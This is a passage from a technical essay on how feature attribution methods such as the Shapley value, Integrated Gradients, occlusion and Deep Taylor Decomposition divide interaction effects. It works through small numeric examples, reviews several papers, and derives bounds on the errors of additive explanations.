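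The 22 can be broken down into Taylor terms. Differentiating a term with respect to xᵢ and multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ scales the term by κᵢ, the exponent of xᵢ − bᵢ in that term. Gradient times input therefore gives feature i the sum of κᵢ · I(κ) over all terms. The linear term of 2 counts once toward x₁'s score, the curved term of 4 counts twice toward x₂'s, and the interaction term of 6 counts once toward each. The scores are 2 + 6 = 8 for x₁ and 8 + 6 = 14 for x₂.

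The gradient at the input overshoots only if the higher-order terms are positive. The OR function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ has an interaction effect of −1 at (1, 1), and both partial derivatives are zero there. Gradient times input therefore gives each feature a score of 0, although the output is 1 and either feature alone would be enough to produce it.

### Occlusion

Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline value, which removes every term that contains the feature and leaves the other terms unchanged. The weight of J(S) is therefore 1 for every feature in S, so the sum of the scores counts the interaction once per feature in S. In the running example, removing x₁ lowers the output from 12 to 4, and removing x₂ lowers it from 12 to 2. The scores are 8 and 10, and their sum of 18 exceeds the output change by 6, the size of the interaction.

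The excess grows with the number of interacting features. In Deng and colleagues' scene classifier, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These scores total 9, but the output is 5. For the OR function, occlusion gives 0 and 0, as gradient times input does. *Prediction Difference*, which averages occlusion scores over several baseline values, counts interactions the same way.

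Covering a whole patch of an image avoids some of the double counting. If both features of the running example belonged to one patch, covering it would lower the output by 12, which is correct for the patch. But the usual version of the method assigns this drop to every pixel in the patch, so a pixel receives credit for effects it did not contribute to.

### The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

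When features are added one at a time to compute Shapley values, the interaction among the features in S appears only when the last of them is added. Across all orders, each feature in S is last equally often, so each receives J(S) divided by the number of features in S. In the running example, each feature receives 3 from the interaction in addition to its single-feature effect, for totals of 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 3 = 7.

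Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. A Taylor term of order k grows in proportion to tᵏ along this line, so averaging its slope over t divides the factor κᵢ from gradient times input by k. Each feature's share of the term is therefore κᵢ / (κ₁ + … + κₙ). For 3x₁x₂, both exponents are 1, so the shares are again one half and the scores 5 and 7.

| Method | Share of a mixed term that feature i receives | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
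|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the baseline | none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | κᵢ | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 1 / (number of features in the term) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | κᵢ / (sum of all exponents) | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give different attributions when the exponents in an interaction term differ. The function x₁x₂² outputs 4 at (1, 2), all of which comes from the interaction. The Shapley value gives each feature 2, whereas Integrated Gradients gives x₁ one third of the output (4/3) and x₂ two thirds (8/3).

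Setting either feature to zero removes the whole 4, which supports equal shares. But raising x₂ by 1 per cent raises the output by about 2 per cent, twice as much as the same change in x₁, which supports a ratio of one to two. However, this ratio depends on how the data are recorded. If the model received z = x₂² instead of x₂, the function would be x₁z, and Integrated Gradients would assign 2 to each feature for the same prediction.

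A second example shows that Integrated Gradients divides the individual Taylor terms of an interaction, not its total effect J(S). The function x₁x₂(x₂ − 2) has no single-feature effects, and its interaction effect at (1, 2) is 0, so both Shapley values are 0. Its two Taylor terms are 4 and −4, with exponents (1, 2) and (1, 1). Integrated Gradients divides each term in proportion to its exponents, which gives 4/3 − 2 = −2/3 for x₁ and 8/3 − 2 = 2/3 for x₂. These scores can't be weighted shares of J(S), because J(S) is zero. For Integrated Gradients, the unifying formula therefore holds in general only when applied to each Taylor term separately, a finer version that Deng and colleagues also give.

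### Three principles of fair allocation

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging the methods with the formula. *Low approximation error* means the terms a method covers make up nearly all of the output change. *No allocation to unrelated features* means a term contributes only to the scores of features it contains. *Complete allocation* means each term's contributions to all the scores add up to exactly that term.

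| Principle | Methods that fail it |
|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Gradient times input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε |
| No allocation to unrelated features | Occlusion by patches, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Complete allocation | Occlusion, occlusion by patches, Prediction Difference |

Grad-CAM scores locations in an inner layer of an image network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass scores backwards, and its ε version gives essentially the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks. Six methods meet all three principles: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, *Expected Gradients* (Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines), Deep SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT. The other eight fail at least one, although the project page of the SJTU XAI Lab, which did the work, gives the number as seven.

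Gradient times input fails a different criterion depending on the point of expansion, although its scores are 8 and 14 in both cases. Deng and colleagues expand about the input for this method and about the baseline for the others. In their expansion, the scores are the first-order terms and omit all the others, so the method fails on approximation error. If the function is expanded about the baseline instead, the scores include every term but count the mixed ones at least twice, so the method fails on complete allocation.

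An earlier list of principles by Deng and colleagues, for seven methods, included the unbiased selection of a baseline, which the later list leaves out. The omission matters because the baseline determines how large the interaction is before any method divides it.

Deng and colleagues compared the principles with two existing tests. On small networks trained to read handwritten digits, methods that meet all three principles usually had lower infidelity, meaning their scores more accurately predicted the effect of removing square patches. On ImageNet photographs, the same methods were "a bit better on average" at placing their highest scores inside a box drawn around the object. The second result is weak evidence about faithfulness because the box marks where people see the object, and the network may rely on the background.

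### Whether a fair division is faithful

If a model has no interactions, the principles require each feature i to receive exactly its single-feature effect ψ(i). So if the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give different scores for a prediction, as they do for x₁x₂², the model must contain an interaction. Matching scores don't rule out interactions, since both methods give 5 and 7 in the running example, where half of the output change is interaction.

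Checking that the scores sum to the output does not help detect an interaction either. Montavon and colleagues point out that the sum would be right even if the output were spread evenly over all pixels or assigned entirely to the first. Deng and colleagues' rule against unrelated features excludes such arbitrary maps, but it does not make an interaction visible. For example, the linear model 5x₁ + 3.5x₂ outputs 12 at (1, 2), as the running example does, and both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients again return 5 and 7. Someone who sees only these two scores cannot know which model produced them, even though setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 5 in the linear model and 2 in the running example.

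Occlusion does better here, although it fails the principle of complete allocation. It gives 5 and 7 for the linear model and 8 and 10 for the running example. The second pair sums to 6 more than complete allocation requires, which shows that the features interact. With more features, positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total, so a correct sum of occlusion scores would not prove that there are no interactions.

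The division is also a convention. Any shares that add up to one satisfy the principles, including 90 and 10 per cent. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies a set of four axioms, including symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that are interchangeable in the masked outputs. This is a good reason to prefer equal shares if one wants a division, but the shares are not facts about the model, because nothing in the four outputs 12, 4, 2 and 0 corresponds to half an interaction.

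When an attribution method works layer by layer, how it splits an interaction term can depend on the order in which the network multiplies the inputs, even if the function, input and baseline stay the same. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃ by first forming u = x₁x₂ and then multiplying u by x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value of the whole function gives each input one third. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley rule at each layer, so u and x₃ receive one half each, and u's half is then split into quarters for x₁ and x₂. If the network multiplied x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ would receive one half instead of one quarter.

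Deng and colleagues do not claim that meeting their principles makes an attribution ideal, and they say the right method depends on the task. For images they lean towards the Shapley value, because Integrated Gradients tends to favour bright pixels. That preference seems reasonable, but it concerns how to share credit.

### What complete attributions have in common

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, ask how much attribution methods can still differ when they share three common properties. The first is completeness with respect to a baseline b. The second is *sensitivity*, which in their sense means that a feature gets a score of zero if it never affects the output. The third is *linearity*, which means that the attribution of f + λg is the attribution of f plus λ times that of g. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline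 have all three.

Let p be any point, and let R be what remains of f after subtracting its first-order Taylor expansion at p:

R(z) = f(z) − f(p) − Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(p) · (zᵢ − pᵢ)

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's lemma states that, for every twice continuously differentiable f, every attribution φ with the three properties satisfies

φᵢ(x, f) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(p) · (xᵢ − bᵢ) + φᵢ(x, R)

The proof uses linearity to explain the constant, the linear terms and R separately and add the results. The constant depends on no feature, so by sensitivity it contributes nothing. Each linear term depends on one feature, so by sensitivity all other features score zero for it. By completeness, that one feature receives the term's whole change between b and x, which is the slope at p times xᵢ − bᵢ.

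We can choose any point p, and changing it shifts credit between the two parts. In the running example, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give the scores 5 and 7. For these scores, three choices of p give the following results.

| Point p | Slope at p times displacement | Attribution of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the baseline | 2 and 0 | 3 and 7 |
| (0.5, 1), the midpoint | 5 and 7 | 0 and 0 |
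| (1, 2), the input | 8 and 14 | −3 and −7 |

At the midpoint, the gradient alone gives the complete scores, and the attribution to the remainder R is zero. R still contains the full interaction effect of 6, because R is f minus a linear function, and subtracting a linear function cannot change an interaction effect. The zero attribution therefore does not mean that the model is practically linear. R's total attribution is zero because R has the same value at the baseline and at the input, and each feature's share is also zero here because the contributions from R's curved and mixed parts cancel.

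Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that every method with the three properties is a perturbation of gradient times input, and they bound the size of the perturbation in terms of the Hessian. If the perturbation is small, such methods may share the faults of gradient times input, such as tending to highlight edges in photographs regardless of what the network has learned. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore regard completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive.

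The lemma supports that complaint only for nearly linear models. For x₁x₂² with p at the baseline, both slopes are zero, the remainder is the whole function, and the properties don't determine whether its value of 4 splits into 2 and 2 or into 4/3 and 8/3. The axioms tightly constrain how methods attribute the part of the model on which the sensible methods already agree, but they constrain the attribution of interactions much less.

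Taimeskhanov and Garreau's proposal keeps only linearity. They assign scores to functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build other models as sums of these functions. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice scores x₁ by the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies over its whole range. Such scores need not add up to the output change, so they no longer appear to be shares of it.

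### Taylor expansions layer by layer

Montavon and colleagues expand a network about a *root point*, an input near x at which the class score is zero. For a photograph of a building, this might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Searching for the nearest root takes a lot of computation and may fail, and the scores need not add up to the output because they omit the higher-order terms. *Deep Taylor Decomposition*, their main proposal, avoids the search by applying a first-order expansion to one neuron at a time and passing the scores back from the output to the pixels.

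A single ReLU neuron is exactly linear while it is active, so the expansion has no remainder. But its output falls to zero along an entire plane of inputs, and the scores depend on which point of the plane serves as the root. For example, a neuron with weights 2, 1 and −1 and inputs 1, 2 and 1 outputs 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Each of the following roots gives different scores that sum to 3. The root (0, 0, 0) gives 2, 2 and −1. The nearest root, (0, 1.5, 1.5), gives 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The root (0.25, 0.5, 1), which changes only the inputs with positive weights, gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

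The last list follows the *z⁺ rule*, which the original method recommends for every layer except the first. The rule gives the third input a score of zero, although removing that input would raise the output to 4, and it subtracts the missing point from the scores of the other two. This is why Deep Taylor fails the principle about unrelated features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls the choice of root critical and describes one alternative, which is to estimate from data the part of the input that carries no information about the output and use it as the root.

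In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory gives no principled way to choose the root, the point around which the Taylor expansion is taken. A ReLU network divides its inputs into *linear regions*, and its gradient is constant within each one. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input, and they prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. Since a linear function has no interactions, an expansion around a valid root cannot capture interactions that arise when the network passes from one region to another.

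If the roots stay fixed when the input moves slightly, Deep Taylor reduces to the gradient at the input times the difference between the input and the root, which is gradient times input when the root is zero. If the roots move with the input, how they move affects the scores of the earlier layers, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the roots lie in practice, using a small three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs. For one of the rules they tested, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for lying in the same region. 13.85 per cent of the roots produced exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output at all. These results are enough to refute a general guarantee, but because the network was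 untrained, they give little indication of how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

Another experiment used a network trained to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. Arras and colleagues reported in 2022 that the z⁺ rule highlights the right objects in this task, and suggested that its known insensitivity to a network's later layers might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.47 per cent accuracy and compared 1,000 heat-maps. The maps changed with the question, but the map for a wrong answer looked the same as the map for the correct one. A heat-map can therefore mark the object a person would point to without explaining why the network chose its answer.

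Defenders of layer-wise methods can reply that using different rules in different layers makes the maps respond to the chosen class again, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues found in 2020, before this critique. Sixt and Landgraf accept the improvement but attribute it partly to the structure of image networks, in which distant locations mix little, and they note that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. This approach also leaves the choice of rules to the user. An overview of layer-wise relevance propagation that Montavon co-wrote in 2019 advised asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

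*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses the framework to separate the contributions of different sensors to a network's output. It writes each output as a linear part plus a "bias" that contains the higher-order terms, including interactions. It treats the root point and the way this bias is distributed among the inputs as two design choices.

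## When leaving out interactions makes an explanation unfaithful

In the running example, the Shapley scores are 5 and 7, and they add up to the correct 12. But with only x₁ present, the model outputs 2, not 5. Whether this makes the explanation unfaithful depends on what people conclude from the scores. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. People use the scores to predict what happens when they remove or keep some of the features.
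2. For any set of features, the predicted change is the sum of the scores in the set.
3. If the features interact, the model's outputs do not follow any such sum.

If all three are true, at least one prediction is wrong.

The second premise just restates the additive form. The third follows from the four-corner difference, which is zero for every sum of one-feature functions, but it needs two qualifications. First, the interaction must be non-zero for the input, baseline and output scale in question. Second, some masked inputs are combinations that never occur, such as a house with eight bedrooms and no floor area. A wrong prediction for such an input is still an error about the function, but it may not matter in practice.

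Defenders of attribution methods reject the first premise. They can say that the Shapley value divides a total among the features and was never meant to predict the outputs for subsets. The output rises by 2 if x₁ enters first and by 8 if it enters second, and x₁'s Shapley value of 5 is the average of the two. They can defend occlusion similarly, since its scores of 8 and 10 are correct for removing one feature at a time.

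I think this reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up most of what people want from the scores. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work on the eligibility criteria of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for patient survival. That is a conclusion about dropping the criterion, but the Shapley value supports only a conclusion about an average over orders. The reply also doesn't work for LIME, because LIME's weights are explicitly chosen to best predict the outputs of masked inputs.

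The first premise is therefore about how people use an explanation. The values 5 and 7 are faithful if a reader uses them to divide 12 between the features, but not if the reader uses them to predict what each feature would produce alone.

### The smallest possible error

The subset error measures how wrong the forecast is. For a set S, it is the actual output change with only S present, minus the change that the scores predict:

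e(S) = f(x_S) − f(b) − Σ φᵢ over i in S

For the Shapley scores of the running example, the errors are 2 − 5 = −3 for x₁ alone, 4 − 7 = −3 for x₂ alone and 12 − 12 = 0 for both. With more features, the Shapley errors have a simple source. The Shapley value gives every feature in an interacting set T an equal share of J(T), but J(T) appears in the output only if all of T is present. If S contains some of T but not all, the forecast for S includes shares of an effect that does not occur:

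e(S) = −Σ J(T) · |S ∩ T| / |T|, over all T with at least two features that are not inside S

Other scores could have smaller errors, but not arbitrarily small ones. Write e₁, e₂ and e₁₂ for the errors with x₁, x₂ and both present. In the difference e₁₂ − e₁ − e₂, each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so both scores cancel and only the outputs remain:

e₁₂ − e₁ − e₂ = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂) = J

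Whatever the scores, the absolute values of the three errors must therefore add up to at least |J|, so at least one of them is |J|/3 or more. In the running example, J is 6, so at least one error has an absolute value of 2 or more.

| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | e₁ | e₂ | e₁₂ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature effects: 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient at the baseline: 2 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
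| Gradient times input: 8 and 14 | −6 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Occlusion: 8 and 10 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Shapley value: 5 and 7 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Best possible: 4 and 6 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, e₁₂ − e₁ − e₂ is 6. The scores 4 and 6 reach the lower bound on the worst error, but they add up to 10 and so are not complete. Completeness forces e₁₂ to be zero, so e₁ and e₂ must account for the whole interaction, and the lower bound rises to |J|/2. The Shapley value reaches this bound, so with two features no complete attribution has a smaller worst error, though an incomplete one does.

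All of this assumes that the constant φ₀ equals the baseline output. LIME fits the constant along with the scores, which adds a fourth error, for the baseline, and lowers the floor to |J|/4, or 1.5 in the running example. If LIME weights the four masked inputs equally and has no penalty term, its scores are again 5 and 7, but its constant is −1.5. Each of its four predictions is off by 1.5, including the one for the baseline, where the model outputs 0.

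### Logic gates

The errors are easiest to interpret when the features and the output are all 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both features are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). A gate has no gradient, so the gradients below come from the polynomial that agrees with the gate on all four possible inputs.

| Gate | J | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Shapley value | Shapley error with one feature present |
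|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁x₂ | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | −½ |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½ |
| XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Gradient times input and occlusion agree because each polynomial is a straight line in either feature alone.

AND, OR and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 all have the same Shapley scores. Removing one feature lowers the output to 0 for AND, leaves it at 1 for OR and lowers it to ½ for the average. The scores predict ½ in all three cases, which is right only for the average. If a credit model approves an applicant who has both a high income and valuable collateral, the Shapley scores do not show whether the applicant needed both or whether either one would have been enough.

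Occlusion distinguishes the three functions, scoring the two features 1 and 1 for AND, 0 and 0 for OR, and ½ and ½ for the third. But for AND and OR, the sum of the scores doesn't match the effect of removing both features. Someone who sees two zeros for OR may conclude that neither feature matters and remove both, and the output then falls from 1 to 0. For AND, the scores add up to 2, twice the actual drop.

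The Shapley value does worse on XOR. It gives both features a score of 0, which correctly divides the total change, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. Yet removing either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1, its full range. A reader who takes a score near zero to mean "no effect", as in the cancer trials, would be wrong about both features. Gradient times input and occlusion correctly predict the effect of removing one feature, but when both are removed, they predict a change of 2 and the output stays the same.

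With three features, interactions can cancel within one feature's score. An example is f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, where the first interaction effect is 1 and the second is −1. All three methods give x₁ a score of 0. The scores of x₂ and x₃ are ½ and −½ under the Shapley value, and 1 and −1 under the other two methods. The score of 0 hides the importance of x₁, because x₂ and x₃ have no effect without it. Removing x₃ raises the output from 0 to 1, and removing x₁ as well brings it back to 0.

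Even when cancellation leaves the scores correct about removing features, it can make them misleading about small changes. For x₁x₂(x₂ − 2) at (1, 2), both Shapley scores are 0, which correctly describes the effect of removing either feature or both. But the slope in x₂ is 2, so it is a mistake to read the zeros as insensitivity to small changes.

### Larger groups of features

An AND of many features makes the errors more lopsided. With 20 features, each has a Shapley value of 0.05, but removing any one of them lowers the output by 1.

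In *Sum-of-Parts Models*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) add up absolute errors over every subset S of d features. Their insertion error is the absolute value of the subset error with a baseline of zero. Their deletion error is the absolute difference between the sum of the scores in S and the drop in the model's output when S is removed from the full input. For an AND of d features, with d at most 20, they prove that the total deletion error of any list of scores is at least about e^(0.664d − 1.159). They prove this by solving a separate optimisation problem for each d, and they conjecture that the pattern continues for larger d.

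The total error grows exponentially with the number of features because the number of subsets does, while the best achievable average error per subset slowly falls. The term "exponential error" is therefore accurate for the total but sounds worse than it is. For an output between 0 and 1, the average is 0.23 at 10 features. At 20 features the bound on the total is about 184,000, spread over 1,048,576 subsets, which is an average of 0.18.

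However, the scores that achieve this average are odd. Giving each of the 20 features a score of about 0.1 comes close, but the scores then add up to 2 when the output is 1. Shapley scores, which do add up to the output, are much less accurate. Removing half the features lowers the output by 1, but the Shapley scores predict a drop of 0.5. Their average error over all subsets stays close to 0.5 however many features there are.

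For insertion errors, by contrast, giving every feature in a single AND a score of zero is right for every subset except the full one, so the total error is only 1. You and colleagues therefore use a sum of two ANDs that share a third of the features. Its total error must also grow exponentially with the number of features, reaching at least about 139 at 18 features. Spread over 262,144 subsets, that total averages only about 0.0005, because almost every subset leaves both ANDs at zero. The theorem rules out a perfect list of scores but does not show that a typical insertion error is large.

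The errors in both theorems come from the products in the function. They would be the same if the features were statistically independent, because neither theorem involves a data distribution. You et al. nevertheless attribute these results to "highly correlated features."

To fix this, they score groups of features and count a group's score only if all its features are present. A single group with a score of 1 then describes an AND of any size without error. They also built image classifiers that work this way, called Sum-of-Parts models. One component proposes groups of image patches, an ordinary network processes each group separately, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the results. On ImageNet, accuracy was 88.8 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent for the original network.

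Sum-of-Parts had mixed results for faithfulness. The usual deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, and a lower result is better. On this test, Sum-of-Parts got 0.393, worse than SHAP at 0.301 and Integrated Gradients at 0.236. It did best when the test removed whole groups, at 0.284. Its guarantee of faithfulness covers which groups enter the sum and with what weights, but not how the network arrives at its result for one group.

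### Evidence from trained models

The floor applies to any model with an interaction, but it does not indicate how large interactions usually are. The relevant experiments are older and used random forests, boosted trees and small networks, so their figures are a poor guide to how often features interact in current large models.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96 per cent chance of survival. LIME's scores were −0.16 for age, 0.41 for sex and −0.03 for ticket class, while SHAP's were 0.41, −0.09 and 0.24. The two methods give opposite signs for all three features. Some of this difference may come from the methods' different definitions, so Gosiewska and Biecek also used Break Down, which adds the features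 in one chosen order and records the change in the prediction at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its Break Down scores over all orders.

In both orders shown, sex comes first and lowers the chance of survival by 19 percentage points. If class comes next, it lowers the chance by a further 6.6 points, and age then raises it by 81.2 points. If age comes before class, age adds 26.6 points and class adds 48. The forest apparently learned that a second-class ticket raises the chance of survival for children but slightly lowers it for passengers in general.

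With sex already fixed, age and class together add 74.6 points in either order, so their interaction is 74.6 − 26.6 + 6.6 = 54.6 points. Any pair of scores for age and class must therefore be off by at least 18 points for at least one of age alone, class alone or the two together. If the scores have to add up to the correct total, the error for age alone or class alone is at least 27 points, which is serious for a prediction between 0 and 100 per cent.

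The passenger is a single example, but Gosiewska and Biecek also ran a benchmark of 5,600 explanations, covering 28 datasets, four models per dataset and 50 predictions per model. They report that about 71 per cent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts they list for each dataset add up to 2,036, or 36 per cent. For random forests alone, the figure is 51 per cent.

Some of these detections are also doubtful, because 205 of the 2,036 came from boosted trees of depth 1. Each of these trees splits on one feature, so their sum is an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these detections to correlations in the data. The output scale is another possible cause, since boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in logits, and converting the sum to a probability creates interactions. The benchmark supports the view that local interactions are common in models of this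 kind, but not the figure of 71 per cent.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanations on models whose structure they knew. Each model was a sum of terms, some of which combined several features, as in log(x₁x₄). They could therefore check the explanations against a correct answer.

An explanation with one score per feature has no separate score for an interaction term, so Carmichael and Scheirer wrote an algorithm, *MatchEffects*, that links terms and scores with features in common. Within each linked group, it compares the total of the terms with the total of the scores. For example, if a model's only term in x₁ and x₂ combines the two, the algorithm compares that term's value with the sum of the two features' scores.

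On 2,000 synthetic models, every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best on these models and on four real datasets (house prices, reoffending, home-equity credit and handwritten digits). The comparison on real data used cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation points in the same direction as the correct one and 1 when the two are perpendicular. SHAP's distances ranged from 0.000 to 0.049, LIME's from 0.062 to 0.949, and those of MAPLE, another method based on local linear models, from 0.270 to 0.962.

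SHAP's low error figures are not evidence that it handles interactions faithfully, because MatchEffects groups terms that share features and compares only their totals. In the running example all three terms fall into one group, so the algorithm would compare 5 + 7 with 2 + 4 + 6 and find no error, although each score differs by 3 from the effect of its feature alone. Exact Shapley values computed against a fixed baseline would always pass, since they give the correct total for any group of features that does not interact with the rest. SHAP's errors on the synthetic models must therefore come mostly from estimating the values. The high figures for LIME and MAPLE are more informative, because they show that these methods can get even the group totals wrong.

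### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues' 2024 *PNAS* paper is often the first thing people cite against SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It concerns a different failure from the one behind the |J|/3 floor. The paper examines whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the model behaves when one feature moves within a small distance δ of its current value, such as whether the output rises or falls.

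Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour, say "rising" and "falling", and uses the scores to choose one. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that behave in the stated way near the input.

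The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

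Under these assumptions, specificity plus sensitivity is at most 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falling" 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this "random guessing".

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of the function's values in between. The function f(z) = z receives a score of 1 and rises at the input. A second function equals 1.5z up to z = 0.8 and 2 − z after that. It also equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so it receives the same score, but it falls at the input. No rule based on the score alone can therefore correctly determine the direction of both functions at the input. The general proof builds such pairs for any two behaviours by changing the model outside the neighbourhood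 until the scores match.

Neither function has an interaction, because each has only one feature, and the models in the general proof are sums of one-feature functions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would therefore hold even if no model ever had an interaction. For such additive models, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients with a single baseline are exactly right about removals but wrong about small changes. The |J|/3 floor concerns removals and requires an interaction. Adding interaction terms to an explanation would lower that floor, but the theorem would still apply.

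The theorem is about worst cases, so it also does not imply that half of all conclusions drawn from SHAP are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about less extreme cases. The first comes from the one-feature models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1 and for a certain range of baselines, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign from the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of the models.

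They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each explanation method could tell if increasing a feature raised the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

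These results are good evidence against using SHAP to decide which way to nudge a feature, but weaker evidence against SHAP in general. Both questions were about the model's behavior near the input, while SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far from it.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. The gradient correctly describes how the output responds to a change in a feature if the change is small enough. Most methods also work for linear models, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. The theorem does not cover features that are only present or absent, because they cannot change by a small amount.

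Querying the model directly also works if there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels. Roughly 20,000 runs of the model are enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test detects such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical only for narrow questions.

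A more recent impossibility result also doesn't depend on interactions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. Its central proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. If retraining can swap the order of two correlated features, a ranking that is true of one model will be false of another. The result covers the Lasso, a linear model with no interactions.

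### When the omission does no harm

If the scores are slopes, leaving out interactions is harmless for small enough changes. At the input (1, 2) of the running example, the slopes are 8 and 7, so raising both features by 1 per cent should raise the output by 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22. The actual rise is 0.221, of which the interaction contributes 0.0006. If both features rise by 10 per cent, the linear estimate grows tenfold to 2.2, but the interaction's contribution grows a hundredfold to 0.06.

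Leaving out interactions is also harmless if the model is additive on the output scale and for the features that people ask about. All the floors are then zero, and the single-feature effects exactly predict the result of every removal.

Finally, interactions may be too small to change a decision. Suppose the model in the running example approves any output above 1. With only x₁ present, the Shapley scores predict an output of 5, while the actual output is 2. The predicted approval is correct because the subset error of 3 is smaller than the predicted margin of 4. If the threshold is 4 instead, the predicted margin is only 1, and the model rejects. An additive explanation can therefore get every number wrong and still predict the decision correctly, provided that the margin is larger than the error. The margin can be calculated from the scores but the error cannot, so relying on this requires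 an upper bound on the error.

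## Bounding the neglected remainder for one input

For a single case, anyone who can run the model can measure the error of an additive explanation. Measuring the first-order remainder takes two runs and one gradient, and measuring the interaction effect of a pair takes four runs. Upper bounds become necessary when a claim covers more cases than anyone can run. For example, a list of 20 scores implies a prediction for each of more than a million subsets of features. A bound on the model's second derivatives bounds the errors of all these predictions.

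### The Hessian-norm bound

Let δ = x − b be the displacement from the baseline to the input, ∇f the gradient and H the Hessian. Along the straight line b + tδ, the output has slope ∇f · δ and second derivative δᵀHδ, which is shorthand for the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all i and j. Integrating the second derivative twice gives the remainder exactly:

f(x) − f(b) − ∇f(b) · δ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀH(b + tδ)δ dt

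The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a Hessian, this is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If M is the largest operator norm of H anywhere on the line, δᵀHδ lies between −M‖δ‖² and M‖δ‖². The weight 1 − t integrates to ½, so

|first-order remainder| ≤ (M/2) · ‖δ‖²

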